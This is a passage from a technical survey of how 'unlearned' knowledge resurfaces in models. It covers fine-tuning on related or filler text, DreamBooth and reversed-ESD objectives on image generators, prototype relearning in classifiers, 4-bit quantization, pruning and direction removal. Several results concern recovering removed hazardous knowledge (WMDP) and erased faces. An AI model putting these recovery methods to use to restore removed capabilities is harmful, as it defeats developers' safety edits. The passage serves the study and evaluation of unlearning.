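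Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose such a shared block, which they call an inhibitor. They reproduced the effect in two small models, a classifier that sorted points on a plane and a one-layer language model with a three-token vocabulary. After the models unlearned two groups, A and B, relearning B restored 93% of the performance on A in the classifier and 73% of the lost performance in the language model.

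To test the idea, they unlearned A first while training the model to keep B, and then unlearned both. This should create a block for A that does not affect B. Relearning B raised the classifier's accuracy on A to only 30%, compared with 93% after ordinary unlearning. Relearning A still raised accuracy on B to 96%, perhaps because the second stage had added a shared block. RMU models based on Zephyr-7B showed the same one-way pattern.

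Separate blocks reduced the recovery, which is good evidence for the explanation, although the inhibitors are inferred from behavior. The classifier is weaker evidence because its groups of points could overlap, and training on B might then teach even a new classifier something about A. Recovery was also greater when the groups overlapped more.

### Suppressing neurons

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the blocks inside larger models. They estimated how much each neuron helps or hinders an answer by multiplying its activation $h$ by the effect of a small change in $h$ on the answer's probability:

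$$A=h\times\frac{\partial P(\text{answer})}{\partial h}$$

A neuron's influence is positive if it supports the answer and negative if it suppresses it. Deleting knowledge should weaken the positive influences, but in the models Yang and colleagues examined, unlearning mostly strengthened the negative ones. They call the new suppressors spurious unlearning neurons, and found them mainly in the parts of the attention layers that control which tokens affect one another.

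The researchers then retrained Llama-3.2 3B models on 10% of a set of forgotten facts about celebrities. Accuracy on the rest rose from zero to 68% for models edited with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU, 48% with gradient difference and 18% with NPO. Accuracy started at zero because the researchers tested only questions that the edited model had answered wrongly. Each question had three options, so if retraining merely made the model guess again, it would get about 33% right. The first three scores are above that level, but the score for NPO is below it and is therefore not evidence of recovery.

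The same problem affects their test with harmless text. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and accuracy on the forgotten facts rose to between 14% and 33% for the standard methods on Llama. Guessing could explain all of those scores, but it is a much less likely explanation for the 64% reached by one model based on Qwen-2.5 that had unlearned the facts through gradient ascent.

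When Yang and colleagues added a penalty on negative influences to gradient difference, retraining on 10% of the facts recovered 15%, compared with 48% without the penalty. This suggests that the suppressing neurons matter for recovery and are not merely a side effect of unlearning.

### Changes along shared directions

Xiao and colleagues describe the shared mechanism in terms of activations. These vary strongly along a few directions that many examples share, and only slightly along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changed the model along the strong directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified model, they derive the share of the change along direction $k$ that relearning undoes:

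$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along the direction, $n$ is the number of training steps and $c$ is a constant. If training has undone 95% of the change along one direction, it has undone only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

This would explain why training on a few facts is enough. The strong directions carry what the facts have in common, so training on any of the facts can supply the needed correction. To test the explanation, Xiao and colleagues compared three versions of an unlearning method that excluded different directions from its loss. After training on T, accuracy on WMDP-Cyber was 31.6% when the strongest directions were excluded, 36.9% when directions of middling strength were excluded and 37.6% when random ones were excluded. The order fits the explanation, but the differences are modest. Excluding the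 strong directions from RMU alone barely helped on the same dataset, lowering accuracy after training on T from 54.6% to 53.9%.

### Repairing the damage around a fact

Relearning could also work without any dedicated block. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. Such a system stores a vector for each person, place or thing and uses the vectors to score statements like "Paris is the capital of France". To forget that statement, an unlearning method moves the vectors for Paris and France. This also worsens the scores of other true statements about them, such as that Paris lies on the Seine. Further training on true statements repairs those scores by moving the vectors back, which also restores the forgotten fact.

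In one experiment, a model unlearned with a method called GraphDPO initially ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as a model retrained without them did. Further ordinary training then brought back about as much as GraphDPO had removed, even after subtracting what the retrained model gained from the same training. This subtraction is needed because facts in a graph help predict one another, so the retrained model can infer some of the forgotten ones.

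Language models also reuse the same weights for many facts, so this kind of repair could happen in them, which would explain why training on the retain set can be enough to restore forgotten knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, training on five examples from the retain set restored most of an RMU model's forgotten knowledge. But nobody can tell which weights in a language model belong to "Paris", and the graph experiments do not show how much of a language model's relearning works this way.

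*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a more general account, in which fine-tuning on a related text revives forgotten knowledge if the text's gradients are more closely linked to answers that contain the knowledge than to answers that don't. This account covers only knowledge added by fine-tuning, so it excludes the pretrained facts that came back most reliably in Deeb and Roger's tests.

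### Similar subject or similar wording

If relearning works through shared features, the choice of training text should matter. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for relearning, reports that text closer to the forgotten subject restores more knowledge of it. For Harry Potter, it compares passages about Harry, general passages about wizards and magic, and "Lorem ipsum" filler.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in this comparison. The training sets differed in size, so one pass through each gave the models different numbers of training steps. When they allowed each set the same number of steps and took the best result during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even the filler worked about as well as the passages about Harry.

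They propose that similar wording matters more than a similar subject. Their measure counts the fewest single-character changes $d$ that turn one string into another and compares it with the length of the longer string:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{d}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

For example, "born in 1948" and "born in 1949" differ in one of 12 characters, so their similarity is 0.92.

In the main experiment, researchers made a model forget ten of the fictitious authors in TOFU, then tried to recover some of the authors' full names by fine-tuning on one of two training sets. The first contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors. The second set was more similar to the forgotten questions (0.45, compared with 0.23 for the first) and consistently recovered more names. After 50 steps of unlearning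 by gradient ascent, questions about the same authors recovered no names, while name questions about other authors recovered some within a few steps.

Yoon and colleagues explain why training on similar sentences brings back forgotten names. Unlearning suppresses the fixed part of an answer ("The full name of the author is...") more than the name itself, because the fixed part appears in many forgotten answers. The training restores that phrase, and the name follows. They also paraphrased the questions before unlearning, so that no single phrase dominated. With enough unlearning, the names then stayed hidden. This supports their explanation, because the paraphrases changed the wording but kept the meaning.

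The successful training set shared more than wording with the forgotten questions, because both asked for names. A block that acts on requests for an author's name would produce the same result, whatever the phrasing. The similarity scores also explain little about the filler text. On the Harry Potter questions, all three sets score between 0.18 and 0.19, so the measure barely distinguishes Latin-like nonsense from English prose. A fragile block that almost any training can disturb would explain recovery with filler better than sentence structure does.

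These accounts are compatible. A block could consist of neurons that suppress knowledge, act along directions that many examples share, and respond to a particular kind of sentence. The accounts differ on which training text will weaken the block, and the experiments with filler and with name questions suggest that this depends on the edit.

### When the fine-tuning teaches the test

All of this assumes that the training text did not teach the model the tested facts. That assumption failed in the control experiment by Feng and colleagues described earlier. Training Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU improved its answers about fictional authors it had never seen. A language model had invented these authors, and their biographies probably follow patterns that another model can learn.

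The objection is strongest where a tester uses such questions without checking a model that lacks the knowledge. Several designs include that check.

| Test | Model without the knowledge | Its result |
|---|---|---|
| Random Birthdays (Deeb and Roger) | never learned the birthdays | at most 31.2%, against 25% for guessing |
| Full names from TOFU (Yoon and colleagues) | retrained without the ten authors | 0% throughout |
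| Knowledge graphs (Fazel and colleagues) | retrained without the facts | some recovery, which they subtract |
| Multiple-choice TOFU (Feng and colleagues) | released before TOFU existed | clear improvement |

The second and fourth rows use the same fictitious authors but give opposite results. Patterns in the biographies can help a model choose among four options, but they cannot supply an unusual full name, and Yoon and colleagues counted only exact names. The test in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also passes the check. It measures how much of a forgotten answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest. Fine-tuning restored this ability in an RMU model, but a model trained only on the retain set remained poor at it after the same fine-tuning.

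Deeb and Roger's datasets of pretrained facts have no such control, because nobody has retrained Llama 3 without those facts. Their result depends on the facts being independent. Patterns in the questions could have raised the scores somewhat, but they would have to be very strong to bring an edited model back to 88% of the base model's accuracy. Testers could estimate the effect of these patterns for dates by asking similar questions about events after the model's training data ended.

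### Formats that change the result

Feng and colleagues also found that recovery depends on the format of the training data. They fine-tuned two models on both multiple-choice questions and running text, one that had unlearned the former and one that had unlearned the latter. Relearning usually needed fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who does not know which format the developer used might therefore choose the wrong one and recover less of the removed knowledge.

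Other results differ on which fine-tuning format recovers the most knowledge. Deeb and Roger ran unlearning on plain sentences but recovered the most by fine-tuning on complete multiple-choice questions. Qian and colleagues recovered more with ordinary text, which raised the accuracy of RMU models by an average of 5% over multiple-choice training, and by as much as 10% for their layered version of RMU. Testing an edit with only one format could make it look more thorough than it is.

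The measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. When Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, fine-tuning brought the edited models back to about the base model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio. When they compared the probabilities of the written answers, the recovery was weaker, particularly for NPO. Deeb and Roger's results also come from multiple-choice tests. Such tests are enough to show that knowledge remains under the information definition, because a model that reliably picks the right letter for facts it could not have guessed must have kept something about them. They don't show that the model could write out the answer without being given four options.

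## Fine-tuning that restores erased concepts in image models

Siddiqui and colleagues had a retrained model to compare with, because their image classifiers took only about three hours to train on a single graphics card. Most relearning tests on language models lack this comparison.

### Photographs that a classifier has to memorize

Their main classifier has about 11 million weights and sorts the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They trained it on 50,000 images, including 5,000 airplanes, and then used various methods to make it unlearn 500 of the airplanes. An ideal edited model would still recognize airplanes but keep nothing it had learned from those 500 pictures.

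Siddiqui and colleagues used published scores of each image's regularity to pick three forget sets of airplane images, one typical, one random and one atypical. The typical set was uninformative because a model retrained without them recognizes such images anyway. The random set had the same problem because most photographs are typical. Only the atypical set could be used to detect hidden knowledge.

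They then fine-tuned the edited and retrained models for ten passes through the retain set, adding 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images, and tested them on held-out forgotten images. The jump from about 50% to nearly 100% mentioned earlier occurred with no forgotten images added, in models edited with SCRUB, which pushes the predictions for forgotten images away from the base model's, and with Circuit Breakers, which changes the activations for those images much as RMU does. The retrained model stayed just under 50%. It had trained on the same retain set from the start without learning to recognize these images, so the edited models' recovered ability must have come from information still in their weights.

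Adding 100 forgotten airplane images helped the retrained model slightly, since learning from one unusual airplane can help a model recognize another. When the 500 forgotten images came from all ten classes, this gain disappeared, but several edited models still reached nearly 100%.

Fine-tuning on the retained images worked better than fine-tuning on test photographs the classifier had never trained on. With the test photographs, accuracy on the forgotten images rose less, especially when Siddiqui and colleagues added few or no forgotten examples. This fits the explanation from the knowledge-graph experiments that relearning is repair, but Siddiqui and colleagues did not test it. Recovery was also weaker when the edit had moved a model's weights far from the base model's.

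Membership inference, a common privacy test, did not detect the hidden knowledge. The test uses a model's loss to predict whether an image was in its training data. Its accuracy was 51.6% on the SCRUB model and 55.0% on the Circuit Breakers model, compared with 52.2% on the retrained model and 50% for guessing. Siddiqui and colleagues used a simple version of the test, and a stronger one might do better.

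The contrast was less sharp on Imagenette, which has larger photographs of the same ten objects that Pham and colleagues erased. Fine-tuning raised the SCRUB model's accuracy on the forgotten images from 85.7% to 93.4% and lowered the retrained model's from 67.5% to 63.5%. The SCRUB model had already scored 18 points higher before fine-tuning, which widened the gap to 30.

### Two ways to fine-tune an edited generator

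Liu and Zhang tested image generators, which have to draw an object rather than just label a photograph of it, as a classifier does. The generators had been edited with ESD and UCE, and the tests used the same ten objects and two kinds of fine-tuning.

DreamBooth is a technique for adding something personal to a generator, such as the user's own dog. The user supplies a few pictures and picks a rare word to stand for the dog. Fine-tuning then minimizes

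$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{word}},t)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{class}}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{class}},t)\|^2$$

The first term ties the rare word to the user's pictures. The second uses ordinary pictures with a general caption, such as "a photo of a dog", to keep the model from drawing every dog like the one in the user's pictures. Liu and Zhang used pictures of the erased object as the examples and gave both terms equal weight.

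Their other procedure reverses ESD. It trains the edited model to match the noise estimate

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon(z_t,c^*,t)+\gamma\,[\epsilon(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing,t)]$$

where $c$ is the erased concept, such as "a photo of a church", $c^*$ is something related but more general, such as "a photo of a building", and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The bracket is the difference that the word "church" makes. ESD subtracts a multiple of this difference, and the reversed version adds one.

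DreamBooth ran for 500 steps, which took about four minutes, and the reversed objective ran for about 200 steps, which took about six minutes. The table gives the share of pictures in which the classifier recognized the object, averaged over all ten objects and separately for four of them.

| Edit | Object | Base model | After the edit | After DreamBooth | After reversed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
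| ESD | average | 74.88% | 0.48% | 46.98% | 76.68% |
| ESD | chain saw | 77.25% | 0% | 54.25% | 78.25% |
| ESD | golf ball | 93.25% | 0% | 33.75% | 95.25% |
| ESD | French horn | 99.75% | 0% | 76.50% | 100% |
| ESD | tench | 68.00% | 0% | 19.75% | 71.95% |
| UCE | average | 74.88% | 11.24% | 58.25% | 48.80% |
| UCE | chain saw | 77.25% | 0% | 98.50% | 43.00% |
| UCE | golf ball | 93.25% | 68.50% | 15.00% | 90.50% |
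| UCE | French horn | 99.75% | 2.50% | 81.00% | 99.25% |
| UCE | tench | 68.00% | 0% | 29.50% | 4.50% |

Liu and Zhang conclude that both edits suppressed the objects without eliminating them. The scores are high enough to show that the edits are not hard to reverse in practice, but they are much weaker evidence about what the edited weights still contained.

### What DreamBooth adds and what it misses

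The golf ball results show that DreamBooth can fail to bring out a concept that is still present. UCE barely erased golf balls. Liu and Zhang's edited model still drew them 68.5% of the time, and *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 80% after a UCE edit. Yet DreamBooth lowered Liu and Zhang's score to 15%. A low score after DreamBooth is therefore poor evidence that an edit deleted the concept.

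High scores may reflect new learning rather than recovery, because DreamBooth is designed to teach generators things they have never seen. Liu and Zhang call it a "potential paradox" that personalization techniques can reinstate a concept that another technique has erased, but they did not test a model that never had the concept. The chain saw score was 98.5%, compared with 77.25% for the base model, which suggests that the example pictures contributed to the result.

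The scores for artistic styles make this more likely. Rembrandt's score, like Caravaggio's, ended far above the base model's, at 0.870 compared with 0.186. The average for five artists was 0.219 in the base model, 0.093 after ESD and 0.666 after DreamBooth. If these scores are right, re-teaching explains them better than Liu and Zhang's view that the styles had stayed latent in the model. However, a picture and a fitting caption usually score around 0.3 on this measure, so values close to 1 may come from a different way of scoring.

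### Where the reversed objective gets its target

The reversed objective gave style scores close to the base model's, averaging 0.217 after ESD. It uses no example pictures, but whether that makes it the cleaner test depends on which model computes the target, and Liu and Zhang don't make this clear.

Their results point to the base model. Let $d$ be the difference that "church" makes in the base model:

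$$d=\epsilon_{\text{base}}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\text{base}}(z_t,\varnothing,t)$$

ESD trains the edited model to answer "church" with the base model's estimate for the empty prompt minus a multiple $\eta$ of $d$. If the edit works as intended and leaves the empty prompt alone, the bracket in the edited model is about $-\eta d$. A target computed by the edited model would then be

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}\approx\epsilon(z_t,c^*,t)-\gamma\eta\,d$$

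which steers further away from churches. Training toward it should strengthen the erasure, not undo it. An actual edit never matches its own target perfectly, but an imperfect match can hardly account for a recovery to 76.68%. The UCE model poses a similar difficulty. It treats "French horn" as the substitute chosen for it, so its own estimates are an unlikely route back to horns in 99.25% of pictures.

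The scores after ESD also follow the base model's scores object by object. They differ by 3.2 percentage points on average, and the gas pump accounts for nearly half of that. Copying from the base model would produce this pattern, but so could undoing the edit from within the edited model.

*Concept Score Relearning*, a later method built on the same idea, states its source openly. A frozen copy of the base model first draws pictures of the erased concept. The program adds noise to them, and the base model computes the target

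$$\epsilon_{\text{base}}(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\eta\,d$$

where $\eta$ now sets the strength of the restoration. If $\eta$ is 1, this is simply the base model's own estimate for the concept's name, so the fine-tuning trains the edited model to imitate the base model. The method needs no outside collection of pictures, but the base model supplies the concept just as pictures would. It also has little practical use to someone who wants the concept, since anyone holding the base model can already generate it.

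How fast a model learns to imitate could still be informative. With the same procedure and about the same number of steps, the tench returned in 71.95% of pictures from the ESD model and 4.5% from the UCE model, so the starting weights made a large difference. To interpret that difference, a tester would need to run the same 200 steps on a generator that had never been trained on pictures of tench. If that generator also reached 72%, the ESD result would not be evidence that the edit had left any of the concept in the model.

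The Van Gogh experiment in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* has the same weakness, since fine-tuning may have taught the models the style again rather than restored it. The base model generated 2,000 training pictures, but fine-tuning ran for 100 steps with one picture per step, so it used at most 100 of them. Afterwards, a classifier found Van Gogh's style in 81.5% to 98.5% of the pictures from models edited with ESD, UCE and two other methods. A hundred pictures may be enough to teach a style, because the generator that Ren and colleagues had trained only on photographs learned to imitate painters from 50 paintings or fewer.

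### Fine-tuning on everything except the erased concept

The simplest way to avoid re-teaching an erased concept is to leave it out of the fine-tuning pictures. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, did this with seven erasure methods. In one task, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities chosen at random. They then prompted it with the erased celebrities' names and checked the results with an automatic face recognizer. In another task, they erased automobiles, ships and birds together, fine-tuned on other objects, and used CLIP to check for the erased ones.

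| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The celebrity scores are the best evidence so far that erased concepts survive in generators. Pictures of other people cannot teach a model what Andrew Garfield looks like, so when the ESD model draws his face again, it must have kept the link between his name and his face. The experiment has no retrained model for comparison, but one is hardly necessary because that link is so arbitrary. The object results are less clear-cut, because a model trained on pictures of trucks could learn something about automobiles.

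Recovery was weaker for the fictional character Iron Man, who reappeared in 10% of pictures after erasure with ESD and in 36.7% after EraseDiff. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, erased objects could appear in response to prompts for something else. For example, some models generated an automobile when prompted for an airplane. This happened with UCE, MACE, ESD and a similar method, SDD, but not with the other three methods.

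This fine-tuning recovered almost nothing from UCE models, although Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth training had raised UCE's average score to 58.25%. The example pictures may explain part of the difference. But learned words and short hard prompts also recover objects from UCE models, so much of the erased knowledge remains and this fine-tuning fails to recover it. UCE redirects each name to its own substitute, so training on pictures of other celebrities is unlikely to change the substitute for "Andrew Garfield". ESD may instead leave a broader block that many names share, much like the shared block in language models.

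Suriyakumar and colleagues derive the effect for a simplified, linear diffusion model. In that model, some of the erased concept returns whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap, even slightly, with the directions that the erasure suppressed. A small gradient can also move the weights a long way along directions in which the loss is nearly flat. The result explains how fine-tuning on unrelated pictures can undo an erasure, but real generators are not linear, and the derivation does not predict how much of the concept will return.

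### Training the wrong part of the model

Fine-tuning may also fail to restore a concept because it changes different weights from those edited to erase it. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* compares the two variants of ESD. Golf balls erased with ESD-u returned after fine-tuning on only 50 images, and Van Gogh's style returned later. The style did not return after ESD-x. The paper's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning updates the weights that ESD-u edits, which are outside the cross-attention layers.

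The LoRA experiment on Van Gogh supports this. The researchers attached the trainable matrices only to attention layers in the U-Net. The style returned in the ESD model, but in the model edited with AdvUnlearn, 72.5% of pictures still lacked it after 100 steps. AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, so the U-Net could learn to produce the style only in response to the altered encoder's output for Van Gogh's name. A tester should fine-tune the text encoder too before treating such a result as a sign of deletion.

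*Projected Gradient Unlearning* also suggests that the golf ball came back sooner than the style because an object is stored in fewer places, while a style depends on many parts of the network working together. Liu and Zhang's reversed objective does not support this idea, since it restored styles about as fully as objects, though a target copied from the base model might hide such a difference.

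*PROBE* (2026), a test for video generators, trains none of the model's weights. It searches only for the embedding of a new word, on the grounds that any recovery must then come from information in the frozen weights. Freezing does prevent the test from storing the concept in the model, but the search uses reference videos, so the embedding can encode part of the concept, as in Textual Inversion.

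### Generators that never saw the concept

*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) compared edited generators with retrained ones. Retraining was practical because the generators were small variational autoencoders, which turn a short list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. One generator drew handwritten digits and was edited to stop drawing the digit 1. The other drew faces and was edited to stop drawing male faces, which had made up about 29% of its output.

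They fine-tuned each edited model, and a model trained only on the retain set, for 50 steps on 20 pictures of the forgotten kind. Then they generated 128 pictures from each and calculated

$$\frac{\text{rise in the edited model's share of forgotten pictures}}{\text{rise in the retrained model's share of forgotten pictures}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the edited model relearned as quickly as a model that had never seen the pictures, and a higher ratio means it relearned faster.

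| Removal method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| Feature unlearning | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | not tested |

Each of the four methods tested on both datasets gave opposite results for digits and faces. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the edited models still encoded the faces but had unlearned the digit.

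The conclusion about faces is reasonable. The published ratios correspond to whole numbers of pictures if, after fine-tuning, the retrained model produced 70 more male faces out of 128 and the edited models produced 93 to 107 more. Chance variation among 128 pictures would rarely produce a gap that large. But each ratio comes from a single run, and a different 20 examples might have given a different result.

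The conclusion about the digit goes too far. If an edit had turned the model into one that never saw the digit 1, the ratio should be close to 1, not 0.27. The edited model relearned more slowly than the retrained model, which does satisfy the definition that asks only for an edited model to be no better. But the slower relearning also shows that the edit left a trace, perhaps a bias against drawing the digit, which a different probe might remove. The zero for gradient ascent is the least meaningful figure in the table, because that method had ruined the generator and its pictures were no longer recognizable as digits.

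Mandal and Gottwald also edited a much larger generator, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, so that it drew Labradors in place of golden retrievers. They remark that an ESD edit of this model was particularly resistant to relearning from a few examples, the reverse of what Liu and Zhang found on Stable Diffusion. Retraining the model was impractical, so they had no retrained version for comparison, and it is hard to say whether the resistance came from deletion, the short fine-tuning or the different architecture.

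### Rebuilding a class from five pictures

In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) found with image classifiers that the retrained model can itself do surprisingly well in a recovery test. A classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer has a weight vector for each class, and the classifier picks the class whose vector best matches the features. An edit can remove a class by corrupting its vector while pictures of that class still have similar features.

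Their test, prototypical relearning, needs no training:

1. It takes five pictures $x_i$ of the forgotten class and computes their features $\phi(x_i)$ with the edited classifier.
2. It averages the features to get a prototype $p=\frac{1}{5}\sum_i\phi(x_i)$.
3. It scales the prototype to length 1 and mixes it with the class's spoiled vector $w$:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,\frac{p}{\|p\|}+(1-\alpha)\,w$$

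4. It puts $w_{\text{new}}$ into the last layer and measures accuracy on the forgotten class.

Ha and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ so that accuracy on the other classes fell by at most one percentage point. In the same kind of classifier, ordinary fine-tuning on a few forgotten pictures had mostly failed to restore the class, or had damaged the rest of the model.

The experiments removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and ten of the hundred in CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy on the removed classes after the test, for the retrained model and for four edited models that still worked well on the other classes.

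| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 58.7% | 44.6% |
| Boundary Expand | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DELETE | 83.8% | 31.7% |
| UNSC | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Fisher | 23.9% | 96.7% |

The retrained model had not trained on any pictures of the forgotten class before the test, which raised its score on that class from 0% to 58.7%. The features it had learned for telling the other nine classes apart also grouped pictures of the tenth, so five examples were enough to label that group. This is re-teaching, so only the part of an edited model's score above 58.7% is evidence of knowledge left over from the forgotten pictures.

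After subtracting the retrained model's score, Boundary Expand clearly failed to remove the class. It works by moving the forgotten pictures into an extra dummy class, which can leave their features intact. UNSC scored 12 points above the retrained model on CIFAR-10 and 29 above it on CIFAR-100. DELETE scored 25 points above it on CIFAR-10 but 13 below it on CIFAR-100. DELETE's 31.7% on CIFAR-100 looks like a partial recovery when compared with zero, but it is no evidence that the method left any of the class behind on that dataset.

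## Edits to weights and activations without training

Five pictures were enough to teach a retrained classifier a class it had never seen, so when a recovery test supplies even a few examples, it can be hard to tell whether the model recovered a capability or learned it from them. Some tests supply no examples and change the weights by a fixed rule, so any capability that returns must already have been in the model. Other tests add information, such as an unfinished picture or a vector taken from the base model, so a success is weaker evidence that the capability was still there.

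### Rounding the weights

Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit or 32-bit number. Quantization rounds it to the nearest point on a coarser scale, so that the model needs less memory. With $N$ bits, the rule is

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is taken over a block of weights and $\Delta$ is the distance between neighboring points. With 4 bits, there are only 16 points. People routinely compress models this way to run them on ordinary computers, so they could undo an edit without meaning to. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantization one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, because it needs no special prompts and no optimization on the forget set.

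Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested quantization on language models edited with gradient ascent or NPO. They used each method alone and with one of two protections for the model's other abilities, either further training on the retain set or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set. On average, the models with protection showed 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

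The table shows results for models that were meant to forget the Harry Potter novels. The score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained model | 14.3 | not tested | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent + prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
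| NPO + prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rounding barely changed the retrained model's score, so it does not by itself help a model recite the novels. But it raised the first edited model in the table from slightly below the retrained model to 62 points above it. Since rounding uses only the weights, the edited model's weights must still have contained much of the text.

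Zhang and colleagues describe that case as a rise from 13% to about 89% of the original knowledge. The first percentage compares the edited model with the full-precision base model, but the second compares it with the 4-bit base model. Measured against the full-precision base model, the second figure would be 76%.

The model trained with gradient ascent and retain training (the gradient difference method) scored much lower on recitation, at 17.9. But quantization raised its score on questions about the novels from 2.9 to 33.7, compared with 36.8 for the quantized base model and 24.1 for the quantized retrained model. It could still answer questions about books it could no longer recite, which a test of recitation alone would have missed.

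Gradient ascent without protection resisted quantization only because it had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the retain set. In the other models, quantization often repaired collateral damage. In a second experiment, on BBC news articles, the model edited with gradient ascent and the prediction penalty scored 23.1 on retain-set questions at full precision and 45.8 at 4 bits, close to the quantized base model's 48.2. A developer who checked only whether the quantized model was still useful would see an improvement.

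The recovery also occurred with GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors. Their results on the news articles were nearly the same as those from simple rounding.

### Why rounding can undo an edit

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200. With 4 bits, the rounding points are 25 apart, and every weight from −12.5 up to 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning moves a weight from 5 to 8, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the rounding points are about 1.56 apart. The 5 becomes 4.69 and the 8 becomes 7.81, so most of the change remains.

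Unlearning tends to change a model's weights only slightly because developers want to preserve its other capabilities. Three common benchmarks use peak learning rates of $10^{-5}$ or less, compared with $3\times10^{-4}$ for training Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weights of the edited and base models round to nearly the same values, so the models behave alike.

They write that a change has to exceed the step size $\Delta$ to survive, which is too strict. A weight that moves from 12 to 13 crosses the boundary at 12.5 and jumps from 0 to 25. If weights lie evenly between the boundaries, a small change $\delta$ crosses one with probability $|\delta|/\Delta$, and each crossing moves the weight by a full step. The average change after rounding is then

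$$\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\cdot\Delta=\delta$$

which is the same as before rounding. On this account, rounding does not delete the update so much as replace thousands of small, coordinated changes with a few large jumps, which adds noise. The forgetting must then be more sensitive to that noise than the knowledge is. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis. It traces the failure to sharp directions specific to the forgotten material, meaning directions in which small errors in the weights are enough to undo the forgetting.

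Under both explanations, a larger update should survive quantization better. Zhang and colleagues tried this by raising the learning rate and changing only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With gradient ascent and the prediction penalty, the recitation score then stayed at about 16 after quantization. But larger updates can also do more damage. With gradient difference, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

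Pruning, another form of compression, sets some weights to zero, typically the smallest. It could undo an edit if the edited weights are still small. Suppose a fact depends on a few large weights, and unlearning suppresses it by changing another weight from 0.001 to −0.02. Pruning the small weights removes the suppression and leaves the fact in place. It would do little to undo an edit to the large weights. Che and colleagues include pruning among the attacks in their benchmark.

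Like rounding, pruning the smallest weights adds no information about the forgotten material. Some pruning methods choose which weights to remove by running sample text through the model, and that text must not contain the forgotten facts.

### Removing one direction

An edit may act mainly by adding the same vector to the activations whenever a forbidden subject comes up. If $\mathbf{u}$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, a tester can remove it from the activations $h$:

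$$h'=h-(h\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

The tester can remove the activations' component along $\mathbf{u}$ while the model runs, or remove it permanently by multiplying the matrices that write to those activations by $I-\mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^\top$. The first method is an activation intervention and the second is weight-space recovery, although both perform the same calculation.

RMU is an obvious target because it trains the model to produce a fixed vector. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports other researchers' suggestion that RMU works partly by detecting harmful prompts and then adding a large vector that overwrites the existing signals. The paper also tested whether the choice of vector matters in its own unlearning method, which adds large vectors too. Random vectors worked much worse than the chosen ones with one set of features, but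 about as well with another. The second result is what one would expect if any large disturbance were enough.

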